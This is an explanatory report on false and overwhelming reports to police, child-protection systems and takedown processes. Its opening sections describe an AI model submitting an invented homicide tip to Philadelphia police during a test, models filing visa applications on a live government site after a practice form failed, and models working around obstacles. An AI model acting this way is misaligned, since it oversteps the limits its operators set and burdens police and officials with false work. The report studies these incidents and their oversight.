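Police learned of the tip 81 days after it arrived.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds it in its own test logs | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police, by the department's account | 81 |
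| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives October 7 as the date of the notice, while Anthropic's report gives October 8, after a technical review. The department called the delay "unacceptable". It did little harm because nobody was working on the tip. If detectives had believed it, they could have spent those 81 days looking for a witness who didn't exist or questioning people on the street named in the tip.

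In response to the tip, the department searched its records, met with Anthropic and checked for a breach, finding no sign of one. Neither the department nor Anthropic has published a figure for what this cost. The department hasn't said which homicide the tip concerned.

Anthropic found the tip while looking for something else. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the company began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, where models had already broken into real systems. It later widened the review to other runs in which Claude could reach the internet, looking first for equally serious incidents and then for milder ones.

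The test's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. A tip form looks harmless, but the harm depends on what the people who receive it are supposed to do next, which a list of forbidden actions doesn't cover.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of unintended action, and describes the impact of all the cases as minimal. The company attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Persistence doesn't seem to explain the tip, because the model faced no obstacle. It did roughly what the test asked, but on a page where it should have done nothing. Anthropic says Claude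 was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though the company says its view may change.

Strictly, a false report needs a sender who knows it is untrue. The model had no memory of a street in Philadelphia, but it may have treated the form as an exercise, and no person at Anthropic knew about the tip until September. The distinction makes no difference to a detective reading the tip, which, as the department pointed out, presented invented information as if it came from someone who knew something about a killing.

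### The visa forms

Persistence better explains another accident. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026. The model's task was to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model closed it, the model submitted applications on the live site instead. The State Department processed none of them.

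An official normally has to decide each visa application, so 20 complete ones would have taken more work than the single tip. These were incomplete, so they were easy to reject. The two accidents suggest that neither careful instructions nor a practice copy is enough while the model can still reach the real site.

### Punishment and prevention

Criminal penalties are best suited to malicious people like Darien, who have a target and a plan and may hold back if they think they're likely to be caught. Detectives caught Darien largely by ordinary means, through an email account, so using AI doesn't always hide the sender. Institutions can also limit the damage by choosing steps they can undo. For example, a school system can end a principal's leave more easily than it can take back a public condemnation.

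Heavy penalties probably do less to deter pranks on parents, because a teenager who expects a panicked text isn't thinking about the police. The charges in Ohio may have worked mainly as publicity. Parents can often settle the matter by phoning the child before calling 911, though that is hard advice to give someone who believes there is an intruder in the house. The case for punishment is stronger when a prankster sends a fake picture to people who are already searching, as in Daejeon, since anyone can foresee that searchers will act on a sighting.

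Neither approach fits an accident. The federal hoax statute, like most laws against false reports, requires intent or knowledge, and nobody at Anthropic had either. The sensible target is the company that ran the agent. A fine for every false submission would give developers a reason to pay for better monitoring, but also a reason not to look for incidents like this one, which Anthropic found and disclosed itself. It seems better to punish late or missing disclosure more severely than the accident. Cross reports that a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, provide remedies to those affected and cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional". Cross mentions no penalty for companies that don't comply.

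Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also moved some evaluations offline, and it says that its new blocking tools stopped every case in its report when it tested them. That test is weak because the company already knew about those cases when it built the tools. Cutting off internet access is a firmer safeguard, but it covers only the company's own testing. Businesses and developers use the same models to run agents that often need the live web to be useful.

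### Hoaxes that nobody hears about

News reports leave out hoaxes that succeed and are never exposed, because they look like ordinary reports, and usually those that fail at once, when a clerk dismisses them or a filter deletes them. The Philadelphia tip would have gone unreported for both reasons, since it was stopped as spam and police didn't know that a machine had written it. The public learned of it only because the sender kept complete logs, searched them and admitted sending it, which a human hoaxer would almost never do.

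These cases can't show how often such hoaxes happen or how often they succeed. If the press reports ten fakes that set off an official response before someone exposed them, there could have been 12 attempts in all, or 1,000, of which 900 failed immediately and 90 worked without anyone noticing. The press is also more likely to report a fake that is easy to disprove, such as a picture showing that a standing bridge has collapsed, than an anonymous accusation that stays in a file.

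Company disclosures have a similar gap. Rijo notes that Anthropic didn't say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often these behaviours appeared, and that its review isn't finished. The rate matters because one false tip in a thousand runs would be much more alarming than one in ten million. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure in a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, but said it underlined the need for independent verification. Without that, a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never checks.

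## Reporting records: child abuse tips and hotline calls

News reports miss most hoaxes, but an institution that must accept every report can count what it receives. The CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), has the largest such record in the United States. It received 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The system is badly overloaded even though companies trying to obey the law sent 99% of those reports.

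### From a company to a detective

The law doesn't require companies to look for offences, and it lets them decide what a report contains. Staca Shehan, a vice president of NCMEC, told a Senate subcommittee that the law doesn't require companies to remove what they report either (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026). Many companies still look for abuse images by comparing uploads with codes of known images, running software that tries to recognise new ones, and taking complaints from users. Software often files the report without anyone at the company looking at it.

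NCMEC then works out, mostly automatically, where the offence happened and which police agency should receive the report. It marks a report as a "referral" if police have enough to act on, usually user details, images and a possible location. It marks a report as "informational" if the company sent too little, or if the image has circulated so widely that companies have reported it many times. In 2025 it made 18.8 million referrals and marked 4.5 million reports as informational. The two figures add up to more than the total, probably because one report can go to several countries. The law requires NCMEC to make every report available to police, so it can't discard bad ones.

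About 77% of the reports concerned users outside the United States. Most of the American ones go to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, 61 groups of police agencies that the Justice Department helps to fund. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people, including police, company staff and NCMEC employees, about what happens next. Parts of the study are out of date because Congress has since raised the fines for not reporting and extended how long companies must keep evidence, but it is still the most detailed account of how reports are handled.

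The Stanford Internet Observatory team found that one task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, which leaves about an hour for each. In that hour the detective has to read the report, decide whether it describes a crime and find out who has jurisdiction, which can take several subpoenas. Officers choose which reports to pursue largely by intuition. A report of a single uploaded picture may lead nowhere or uncover serious abuse. One such report led to the arrest of five people, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse.

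### The file nobody opened

A poor report takes police more work than a good one, partly because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching someone's private files. The amendment doesn't bind private companies, and under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a company's search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. An officer can therefore open a picture that a moderator opened before reporting it, but may need a warrant if software reported the picture and no employee looked at it.

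Two court rulings made this a daily problem. In United States v. Ackerman (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is part of the government, or at least its agent. NCMEC then stopped opening files that the reporting company hadn't viewed if the report was going to American police. In United States v. Wilson (2021), another appeals court held that a match with a picture company staff had viewed earlier doesn't remove the need for a warrant, though two other appeals courts had accepted such matches. Courts can throw out evidence from an illegal search, so cautious officers get a warrant whenever they are in doubt, and some do so even when the company says it viewed the file.

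In 2023, the task forces received 591,917 reports that had at least one file attached and enough information to act on, according to figures NCMEC gave the Stanford Internet Observatory. In 237,451 of them (40%), the reporting company hadn't marked any file as viewed or publicly available. If an officer spent just one hour on a warrant for each of those reports, the warrants would occupy nearly 120 people full time for a year.

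Police spend some of their time on memes. People share certain illegal pictures widely, as a joke or in outrage, and police have no interest in most of them. The reporting form has a box for "potential meme", but many companies don't tick it, and NCMEC can't open a file the company hasn't viewed to check. An officer may therefore get a warrant from a judge, only to find a picture that police have seen hundreds of times. The researchers heard of no judge who had refused such a warrant, so the step takes time without filtering out weak reports. It does stop police from reading private messages solely because software flagged a file, which is a real protection because automated detection is unreliable when the material it looks for is rare.

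Companies have reasons not to view files, since viewing abuse images harms moderators and a large service may find more than its staff could review. Moderators at one company stop a video as soon as they see abuse, so the company leaves blank the box on the form that asks whether someone viewed the entire file.

The same constitutional rules make it hard to tell companies how to improve their reports. If the government makes a company search its users' files, the company becomes the government's agent and a court may exclude the evidence it finds. NCMEC therefore explains good reporting in calls with new companies but doesn't write the advice down, since defence lawyers could use a document to argue that NCMEC was directing the companies. When the staff who took the call leave, the company can lose the advice. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting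 System* recommends that another nonprofit publish a list of the most important fields in a report.

### Overload without an attacker

Companies have a strong reason to send a report whenever they are unsure. For example, a moderator may find an explicit picture of someone who could be 17 or 22. Reporting it would waste some police time if the person is 22, but the company may break the law by not reporting it if the person is 17. Staff at one company new to the system told the Stanford Internet Observatory that they thought it best to over-report, then asked the interviewers whether that was right.

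Software makes the problem much larger. One company switched on image matching and within 90 minutes had enough matches, many of them wrong, to keep its moderators busy for eight months. A system that reports every attempted upload can send 60 reports about one person who tries to upload the same picture 60 times. Belgian police received more than 500 reports about a single offender in five months.

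The REPORT Act extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement in 2024, with a similar effect. Companies sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to Shehan, who says the new figure is closer to the true scale of the crime. Earlier underreporting very likely explains part of the rise, as few companies had reported trafficking voluntarily. But NCMEC found quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of the enticement and trafficking reports that Meta sent in 2025, and police couldn't pursue many of them.

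This overload comes from senders trying to comply with the law, not from an attacker. The law fines them for failing to report but does not penalize useless reports. The result resembles the crying-wolf model of bank reporting.

Unlike the banks in that model, which the government can fine for laundering they never looked for, online companies have to report only what they know about and can choose not to scan. Apple sent 267 reports in 2023 and Telegram sent none, while Facebook sent 17.8 million. A fine for useless reports could therefore backfire, because a company could avoid it by scanning less. The volume of reports is so high partly because a few large companies search thoroughly, and if they stopped, police would lose good leads along with the bad ones.

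The totals are also a poor measure of how much abuse occurs. They fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, mainly because Meta began combining reports about the same viral picture. Souras, also speaking for NCMEC, told Congress that the organization had expected the drop and that the combined reports still contained details of every user.

### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC began counting reports linked to generative AI in 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, or about 7% of all reports. These aren't counts of hoaxes, because US law bans generated sexual images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child, and a report of such an image is a true report. Many generated images also show real children. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's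 life.

About 1.1 million of the AI-related reports in 2025 came from Amazon, so that year's jump does not show that offenders made 20 times as many pictures. Amazon had scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models, and it removed and reported every suspected match. These counted as AI reports because Amazon was building an AI model, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes a spokesperson as saying that none of them concerned AI-generated material. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack the information police need.

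Almost all of the reports were also wrong. Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people had reviewed the matches and confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports as CSAM. It retracted the other 1,093,671. The scan's precision was therefore 0.4%, or about one true report in 250.

The base rate explains much of this. If "billions" means at least two billion items, the software wrongly flagged at most about one in 1,800 harmless items. The public web contains so little known abuse material that even this low error rate produced 250 false matches for each true one. In Amazon's photo-storage service, by contrast, employees checked each match before reporting it, and the company reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts.

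The bad reports probably took up little police time, because none gave a location or a suspect to investigate. They did more damage to public understanding. In an open letter, Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, complained that NCMEC's presentation of its figures had led people to think Amazon's AI products were unusually prone to generating abuse images, when in fact the company had been cleaning its data.

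NCMEC has since taken Amazon's reports out of its AI total. Its *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page of running statistics, now lists more than 400,000 reports for 2025, still about six times the 2024 figure.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and writing prompts to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
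| Users altering or otherwise using a CSAM file with an AI tool, without prompts | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | More than 200,000 |

The figure in the last row has changed since March, when NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put it at 133,000. The categories then added up to about 70,000 fewer reports than the total, and the newer figure closes that gap. So half of the remaining AI reports don't contain enough information to show what the AI did. Fewer than one in 50 clearly involve users who generated or possessed AI-made material, the category that the headlines suggested.

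Companies rarely say when an image or video they report is synthetic. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000. Part of the gap exists because the reporting form has had a box for this only since October 2023. Both counts are probably too low, because staff will miss the most realistic fakes and can't open many of the files. The label matters to police, who may spend weeks looking for a generated child they believe is real, or stop looking for a real child in danger because they believe the image is synthetic.

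### The Senate inquiry

In March 2026, Senator Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked NCMEC which companies were sending poor reports (Grassley, 2026). About 10% of the 2024 reports contained too little information to show where the offence took place, and the share was again above 10% in 2025. NCMEC's answer led him to open an inquiry in April into eight companies that had sent 81% of the 2025 reports.

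The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) lists their failings:

- Amazon's AI unit gave usable location data in none of its 1.1 million reports, and Grindr in 4% of its 111,000, down from 35% a year earlier.
- TikTok, which sent 3.6 million reports, routinely included material that had nothing to do with child exploitation.
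- More than 90% of X.AI's 135,000 reports were at first unusable. The company later sent them again with fuller details.
- Police who gave feedback on Snapchat's reports said they could not act on more than 80% of them.

The Snapchat figure covers only the reports on which police commented, and busy officers may comment mostly when something annoys them. The companies also dispute parts of NCMEC's account. Meta (2026) admitted that its expanded scanning of Instagram had produced a wave of duplicates in mid-2025, but said that a coding error at NCMEC had also been sending low-priority reports straight to the task forces. Meta says that fixing the error cut the number of its reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, excluding reports about abuse images. If Meta is right, detectives could not have told the effect of the error from a rise in crime.

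By August, NCMEC had told the committee that all eight companies had improved. Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them, and Grindr agreed to resend about 54,000 reports with better location data, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Roblox had said in June that it would raise its reporting threshold (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*, 2026). Publicity brought about these changes without a new law. But the evidence for them is NCMEC's letter and the companies' statements, and the 2026 figures that would test them aren't out yet.

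### What a deliberate flood could do

Amazon's reports were harmless to police. They all came from one known account and contained nothing to investigate, so nobody had to read them individually. Someone trying to exhaust investigators would need reports that looked worth pursuing, but far fewer of them.

Suppose a detective receives 2,000 reports a year and has an hour for each. Then 200 false reports arrive with a believable account and location, and each takes three hours because the detective needs a warrant to open the file. The number of reports has risen by 10%, but the false ones take up 600 hours, or 30% of the detective's year. A detective who was already behind would have to drop several hundred other reports, and nothing in a report reliably shows which ones are safe to drop.

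The CyberTipline's public form is another weak point. It received about 170,000 reports in 2025, fewer than 500 a day, and 5,700 of them came directly from victims. An extra 500 false reports a day would add less than 1% to the CyberTipline's total, so they would hardly show in the annual figures, but they would cut the share of public reports that come from victims from about one in 30 to one in 60. Staff also could not sort varied, machine-written accounts by matching codes, as they can with copies of a known picture.

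False reports that reach NCMEC through a company may do more harm than those from the public, since they carry the company's name and often an account holder's details. One possible source is harmless pictures altered to match the codes of known abuse images, although nobody has published a case of someone using them to flood NCMEC. A company that reports matches automatically would pass these pictures on without anyone opening them, and unopened files take American police more work to investigate.

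The 2026 remedies depended on the senders being identifiable companies that cared about their reputations. NCMEC could phone them, a senator could embarrass them, and Amazon could retract a million reports after checking them. None of these remedies works on an anonymous sender, who has no reputation to protect and won't retract reports.

### Planted material

Someone can also use illegal images to target one person, by putting them in that person's account or sending them in that person's name. The clearest documented case predates generative AI. Barry Ardolf, of Blaine, Minnesota, broke into a neighbour's Wi-Fi after a quarrel, opened email accounts in the neighbour's name and used them to send child abuse images to the neighbour's colleagues. He also used the connection to send threats to Vice President Joe Biden, which led the Secret Service to the neighbour. Investigators then monitored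 the network's traffic, which cleared the neighbour and led them to Ardolf. In 2011 a federal judge sentenced Ardolf to 18 years in prison.

The neighbour was fortunate that the law firm they worked for looked into the emails and that the attacker kept using the same network. Many people would have neither advantage. Possessing the images is itself a serious crime, so a person accused of it has to explain how the images got there, and an innocent person usually doesn't know.

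Hacked accounts cause the same trouble more often. One officer told the Stanford Internet Observatory that a particular platform often reported accounts that had been hacked and used to share CSAM. The platform listed password change dates that suggested hacking, but never said it suspected this. The officer felt obliged to investigate the original owner each time, and in a recent case confirmed that the account had been hacked. The hackers may only have wanted to share images without using their own names, but the owners still face an investigation.

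The officer could have set such reports aside if the company had noted that the account might have been hacked. Companies hesitate to include such suspicions. One employee told the researchers that reports should contain as little interpretation as possible, because lawyers may quote them in court and a wrong guess could ruin a prosecution. Another company phrases its suspicions as points for police to verify, and officers find those reports exceptionally helpful.

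A user can lose an account faster than police can investigate. A former employee of one company said it suspended users from all its products after a match with its own list of abuse images. An employee personally checked each image before the company added it to that list. With software as inaccurate as Amazon's web scan, the same rule would have locked out about 250 innocent people for each guilty one. Meta also works to disable other accounts that it can confidently link to a serious offender, so a person whose account is broken into could lose several accounts.

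### Child protection hotlines

The American system for reporting child abuse at home has the same imbalance. Every state requires some professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse, and most punish them if they don't. The law protects people who report in good faith, even if their suspicion is wrong. Once a hotline accepts a report, a caseworker usually visits the family, may question the children and can start a process that leads to their removal. A false report can therefore do great harm, and until recently callers in most states could report anonymously.

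Deliberately false reports were uncommon before generative AI. The best-known estimate comes from Canada, where Nico Trocmé and Nicholas Bala analysed a national sample of child protection investigations from 1998. Caseworkers did not substantiate more than a third of the allegations, but they judged only 4% of all allegations to be intentionally false. The share was 12% when parents were disputing custody or access. Neglect was the most common false allegation, and anonymous callers and parents without custody made false reports most often.

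These figures rest on caseworkers' judgement, so they may have classified a good liar's report as substantiated, or as unproven but honest. Even so, counting unproven reports as false would be a serious mistake. In the Canadian sample, caseworkers thought roughly eight unproven reports were honest for each one they thought was invented. A hotline with rules strict enough to exclude every doubtful caller would mostly turn away people who were worried about a child.

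Since September 2023, Texas has barred its child protection agency from accepting anonymous reports. Callers must give a name and telephone number, which the agency keeps confidential. If they refuse, the hotline worker must tell them that they can report to the police instead. Knowingly making a false report was already a felony, but prosecutors could seldom charge callers they could not identify.

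A count of reports before and after the change can't show by itself whether the change worked. The rule deters frightened relatives and neighbours as well as liars, and losing either group's reports lowers the total. Texas had also narrowed its legal definition of neglect in 2021, which affects how many reports its staff accept. A better test would be whether the share of investigations that find abuse rose after September 2023 without a rise in serious injuries to children whom nobody had reported.

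The rule also has a weakness that matters more as voices become easier to fake. Callers can invent names, so a name is of little use unless staff verify it. The telephone number is more useful because staff can call it back, which may deter a person with a grudge and only one phone. The rule won't much hinder someone who has many numbers and a different synthetic voice for each call unless staff check that the number belongs to the person named.

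## Notice records: takedown demands and mass flagging

Staff at the Texas hotline can at least call a person back, but search engines receive too many complaints to do that. In the first half of 2026, Microsoft's Bing received copyright requests covering 254.7 million web addresses, about 16 every second, and accepted 99.71% of them, according to Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests*. Those figures exclude requests that failed a preliminary check. Most of the requests that passed are probably valid, since companies that search for pirated films and software send them in bulk. But at that volume, a false request with every field completed is very likely to be accepted too.

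### Why removal is the safe choice

A platform may have to pay if it leaves disputed material up, but it almost never has to pay for removing lawful material, because copyright law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act both protect it from liability. Copyright law does require the platform to follow the put-back procedure.

Suppose moderators think an intimate-image request has only a 1 in 20 chance of being valid, and that the FTC would penalise one wrongful refusal in ten. Refusing the request then costs the platform about $265 on average (0.05 × 0.1 × $53,088). Removing the image costs the post's advertising revenue, which is usually very little. An hour of investigation might cost $40, which is less than refusing without investigating but much more than removing the image. A platform that considers only cost will therefore remove the image without investigating.

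Some companies resist. Automattic received 2,016 copyright notices for its blogging service WordPress.com in the second half of 2024 and removed something in response to 16% of them. Its staff rejected 75% as incomplete and 8% as abusive. An abusive notice may be formally complete, but it targets fair use, material that nobody can copyright, or work that the sender doesn't own. The digital-rights group EFF describes refusing such a notice as a way for a company to stand with its users. Refusing also carries a legal risk, because a company that mistakenly refuses a valid notice can lose its safe harbour for that material.

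Rejection rates are a poor measure of fraud. In 2020 WordPress.com rejected 83% of notices, Reddit 27%, Google about 10% and Bing less than 0.5%, according to TorrentFreak's *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year* (2021). Fraud alone is very unlikely to explain such a wide gap, because the companies count notices differently. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, counts duplicate notices as incomplete, which raises its rate. Microsoft leaves out requests that fail its first check, which lowers its rate.

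The best-known assessment of the notices themselves is a 2016 study by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They checked a sample drawn from more than 100 million requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine by automated systems. Nearly a third raised some question about validity, and about one in 25 targeted material that plainly wasn't the work the sender claimed to own. These were mostly mistakes made by error-prone software, years before language models could generate convincing notices.

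### How a false claimant uses the waiting period

A copyright notice needs a signature, the name of the work, the location of the alleged copy, contact details, a statement of good faith, and a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner. The sender doesn't have to prove any of this. A host can check that every item is there, but it usually can't tell whether the information is true.

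Suppose a shop owner sells printed mugs through a hosted website, and a rival wants the shop out of the way before Christmas.

1. On Monday, November 30, the rival sends a complete notice claiming to own the shop's product pictures. The host removes them that day and emails the shop owner a copy of the notice.
2. On Wednesday, December 2, the shop owner sends a counter-notice, and the host forwards it to the rival.
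3. The rival could now go to court to keep the pictures offline, but does nothing.
4. The host restores the pictures between 10 and 14 business days after it received the counter-notice, which means between December 16 and December 22.

The shop has lost most of the season because of a form that took the rival a few minutes to fill in. The rival only needed the delay, not a win in the dispute. The wait gives a genuine owner time to sue before an illegal copy comes back, but any wait long enough for that can also hurt a seasonal business or bury a news story. A host that spots the fraud can refuse the notice at the start, as Automattic does, but after removal the law offers the uploader nothing faster than the counter-notice.

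Few uploaders file counter-notices. WordPress.com received six in the second half of 2024, fewer than one for every 50 valid notices. Copyright reports about material hosted by the internet company Cloudflare rose from 11,508 in the second half of 2024 to 124,872 in the first half of 2025, according to its *Transparency Report*. Cloudflare acted on 54,357 of them and received four counter-notices. These low counts are consistent with nearly all the removals being right, since a pirate has no wish to swear an oath and invite a lawsuit. They are also consistent with innocent people giving up, or not wanting to give their home address to a stranger who had just lied about them.

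Owners of pages removed from search results have even less protection. The put-back rule covers material that a host stores for its users, and a search engine has no such relationship with most of the sites it lists. The site owner has to notice the removal and persuade the search engine to reverse it.

### Google's suit over fake notices

The largest documented fraud exploited that gap. In November 2023, Google sued two residents of Vietnam who appeared to be connected with websites selling printed T-shirts. Google said they had used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, mostly belonging to rival shops. It suspected them of targeting more than half a million others (Google, 2023).

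The notices were often crude. The senders gave false names and claimed to act for Amazon, Taylor Swift or the Philadelphia Eagles. They sometimes typed "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" in the company name field. Google still temporarily removed a significant number of the pages. Its form required the typed signature to match the typed name, but a match doesn't show that the person exists. Google reviews requests covering more than 600 million web addresses a year, using people and software, and relies heavily on senders' statements.

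The worst attack hit a large retailer that spent tens of millions of dollars a year on Google's search advertising. Between August and December 2022, the senders targeted more than 35,000 of its web addresses. Google estimated that the retailer lost over $5 million in sales and that Google itself lost between $2 million and $3 million in revenue. Per address, that is roughly $140 for the retailer and between $55 and $85 for Google. The senders almost certainly spent far less per address.

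Google's announcement, *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, put the total at over 100,000 businesses' websites. The court complaint counts web addresses, and one retailer accounts for about 30% of them, so the number of businesses must be much smaller.

Neither defendant responded, and in September 2024 a federal judge in the Northern District of California granted Google a default judgment (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024). Because nobody contested the case, no court tested Google's evidence. The order permanently bans the two from sending false notices, opening Google accounts or promoting their sites through Google's products. Google had also asked for damages, but the order awards none. Enforcing the bans against people abroad who have already used false names would also mean tracing any new accounts they open. Suits over false notices are rare. *Judge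 Awards WordPress Owner Damages in False DMCA Takedown Case* (Esquenet and Bulger, 2015) reports that a magistrate judge made the first award of damages for a false notice 16 years after Congress passed the DMCA, in a case Automattic brought.

### Forged originals

Some senders forge evidence as well as their identity. They copy an unwelcome article onto another website, backdate the copy, and report the original as the infringement. A reviewer who compares the dates will mistake the original for the copy and accept the claim.

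The British think tank Tax Policy Associates describes a false copyright claim against it in *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024). After it published an article on November 23, 2023, someone sent Google a notice claiming that the original was a page on another site, whose address contained the date November 4. The notice called the real article "completely infringing", an unusual phrase for a lawyer. Tax Policy Associates searched for the phrase in Lumen, a Harvard project that collects takedown notices from Google and other companies, and found 180 notices with identical text, each from a fake company. Journalists had already exposed a Spanish firm, Eliminalia, that sold this service on a large scale.

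Google seems to catch most fraudulent takedown notices. A York University summary of Lumen's research lists 33,988 deliberately fraudulent attempts to remove articles between June 2019 and January 2022, of which 99.2% failed and about 300 succeeded. The researchers could count only the frauds they recognised, so the real success rate may be higher. A low success rate also protects people less when attempts take little effort. If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance, someone who tried 100 times would have a better than even chance of removing the article. Google would probably notice 100 similar notices about one page, but it would find them harder to connect if each used a different name and story.

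### Which notices a machine wrote

The clearest case of generated text involves Enforcity, a paid copyright-protection service. In its *Transparency Report Update* (2026), Automattic describes large volumes of AI-generated notices from Enforcity, many about content that didn't exist on Automattic's services. Automattic processed 838 of the firm's notices in the second half of 2025, about a third of all notices WordPress.com received in that period, and could act on none of them. Some pointed to blank pages or to searches that returned no results.

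Automattic contacted Enforcity repeatedly, but the notices kept coming. Automattic suspects that Enforcity and similar firms are paid by the number of reports they send, regardless of quality. Enforcity has suggested that technical problems with web addresses may explain the rejections and says it is improving its checks. Even if the notices were mistakes rather than false reports, reviewing 838 of them at 15 minutes each would occupy one reviewer for about five weeks while people with genuine complaints waited.

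Other cases involve less AI than one might expect.

| Case | What the sender wanted | Evidence of generated content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcity's notices, 2025 | Removal of pages from WordPress.com | Automattic identifies the notices as AI-generated | Automattic |
| "Commonwealth Legal", a fake law firm | A link to another website | AI-generated portraits of its lawyers | 404 Media |
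| Backdated articles, 2023 | Removal of an article from Google's results | None; 180 notices share the same text | Tax Policy Associates |
| T-shirt sellers' notices, up to 2023 | Removal of rival shops from Google's results | None; Google doesn't mention any | Google |

404 Media's *A Law Firm of AI Generated Lawyers Is Sending Fake Threats* describes a fake law firm that wrote to a blogger named Smith about a photograph. The firm asked for a clickable link beneath the photograph rather than its removal, apparently to improve another site's search ranking. No institution had a duty to respond, so the case shows only that someone found it worthwhile to generate faces for a firm of fake lawyers.

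The backdated articles probably came from a template, since there would be little reason to use a language model to produce the same text 180 times. Forging the original doesn't take AI either, because the forgery is meant to be an exact copy. AI would be more useful for filling the fake news site with plausible articles and wording every notice differently. A search for one odd phrase would then no longer uncover the other notices.

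### The first months of the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Outsiders can see some copyright fraud because companies publish counts of notices and send copies to Lumen. There is no equivalent record for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which doesn't require platforms to report how many removal requests they receive, how many they refuse or how many images they later restore. On May 19, 2026, the day the removal duty took effect, Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers who studied the CyberTipline, asked platforms in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* to publish these figures by the end of the year. Until they do, outsiders can't estimate how many requests platforms receive or what share are false.

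Misuse is hard to document because the Act doesn't require platforms to tell uploaders who complained or why. A person whose lawful picture disappears may never learn that someone lied about it. An absence of exposed cases after half a year is therefore weak evidence that the system works well.

So far, the most visible enforcement has been against people who publish the images. In September, a judge sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence, according to Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Strahler had pleaded guilty in April. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security also seized two websites that distributed AI-made sexual images, the campaign group NCOSE reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). These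 cases rest on the Take It Down Act's criminal provisions, which took effect when the president signed the act in 2025.

The FTC has mostly issued warnings to platforms and collected complaints about them. It wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline, including Meta, X, TikTok and Automattic, and to 12 firms whose software digitally undresses people in photographs. Its complaint site also covers platforms that have no process for requesting a takedown (FTC, 2026). In late September it was still explaining how victims could report a platform that had not acted within 48 hours (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Any FTC fine against a platform for ignoring a request has had little publicity.

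The FTC's complaint site pushes platforms toward removal. A person whose false request fails can complain that the platform ignored it, and the platform then has to defend its refusal. The site offers nothing comparable to an uploader whose lawful image the platform removed. The FTC also suggests that platforms give each request a confirmation number and keep victims informed, which would help genuine victims prove a delay but would not test whether a request is true.

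Critics and supporters of the Act disagree more about which mistake is worse than about the facts. Pfefferkorn objects to the short deadline and the lack of an appeal or a penalty for bad-faith requests. She expects sex workers and queer and trans people to face the most risk, because their lawful pictures attract hostile complaints. She also notes that President Trump promised to use the law against unflattering speech about himself.

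Supporters can point to how badly the older system treated victims. In the audit of X, the site left up every AI-generated nude that researchers reported under its nudity policy but quickly removed comparable ones reported under copyright law, a contrast Hindi also notes. Pfefferkorn accepts much of this. In her research on AI-made sexual images, victims feared that anyone who looked them up online, such as an employer or a new partner, would find the pictures. A duty to remove the pictures could ease that fear considerably.

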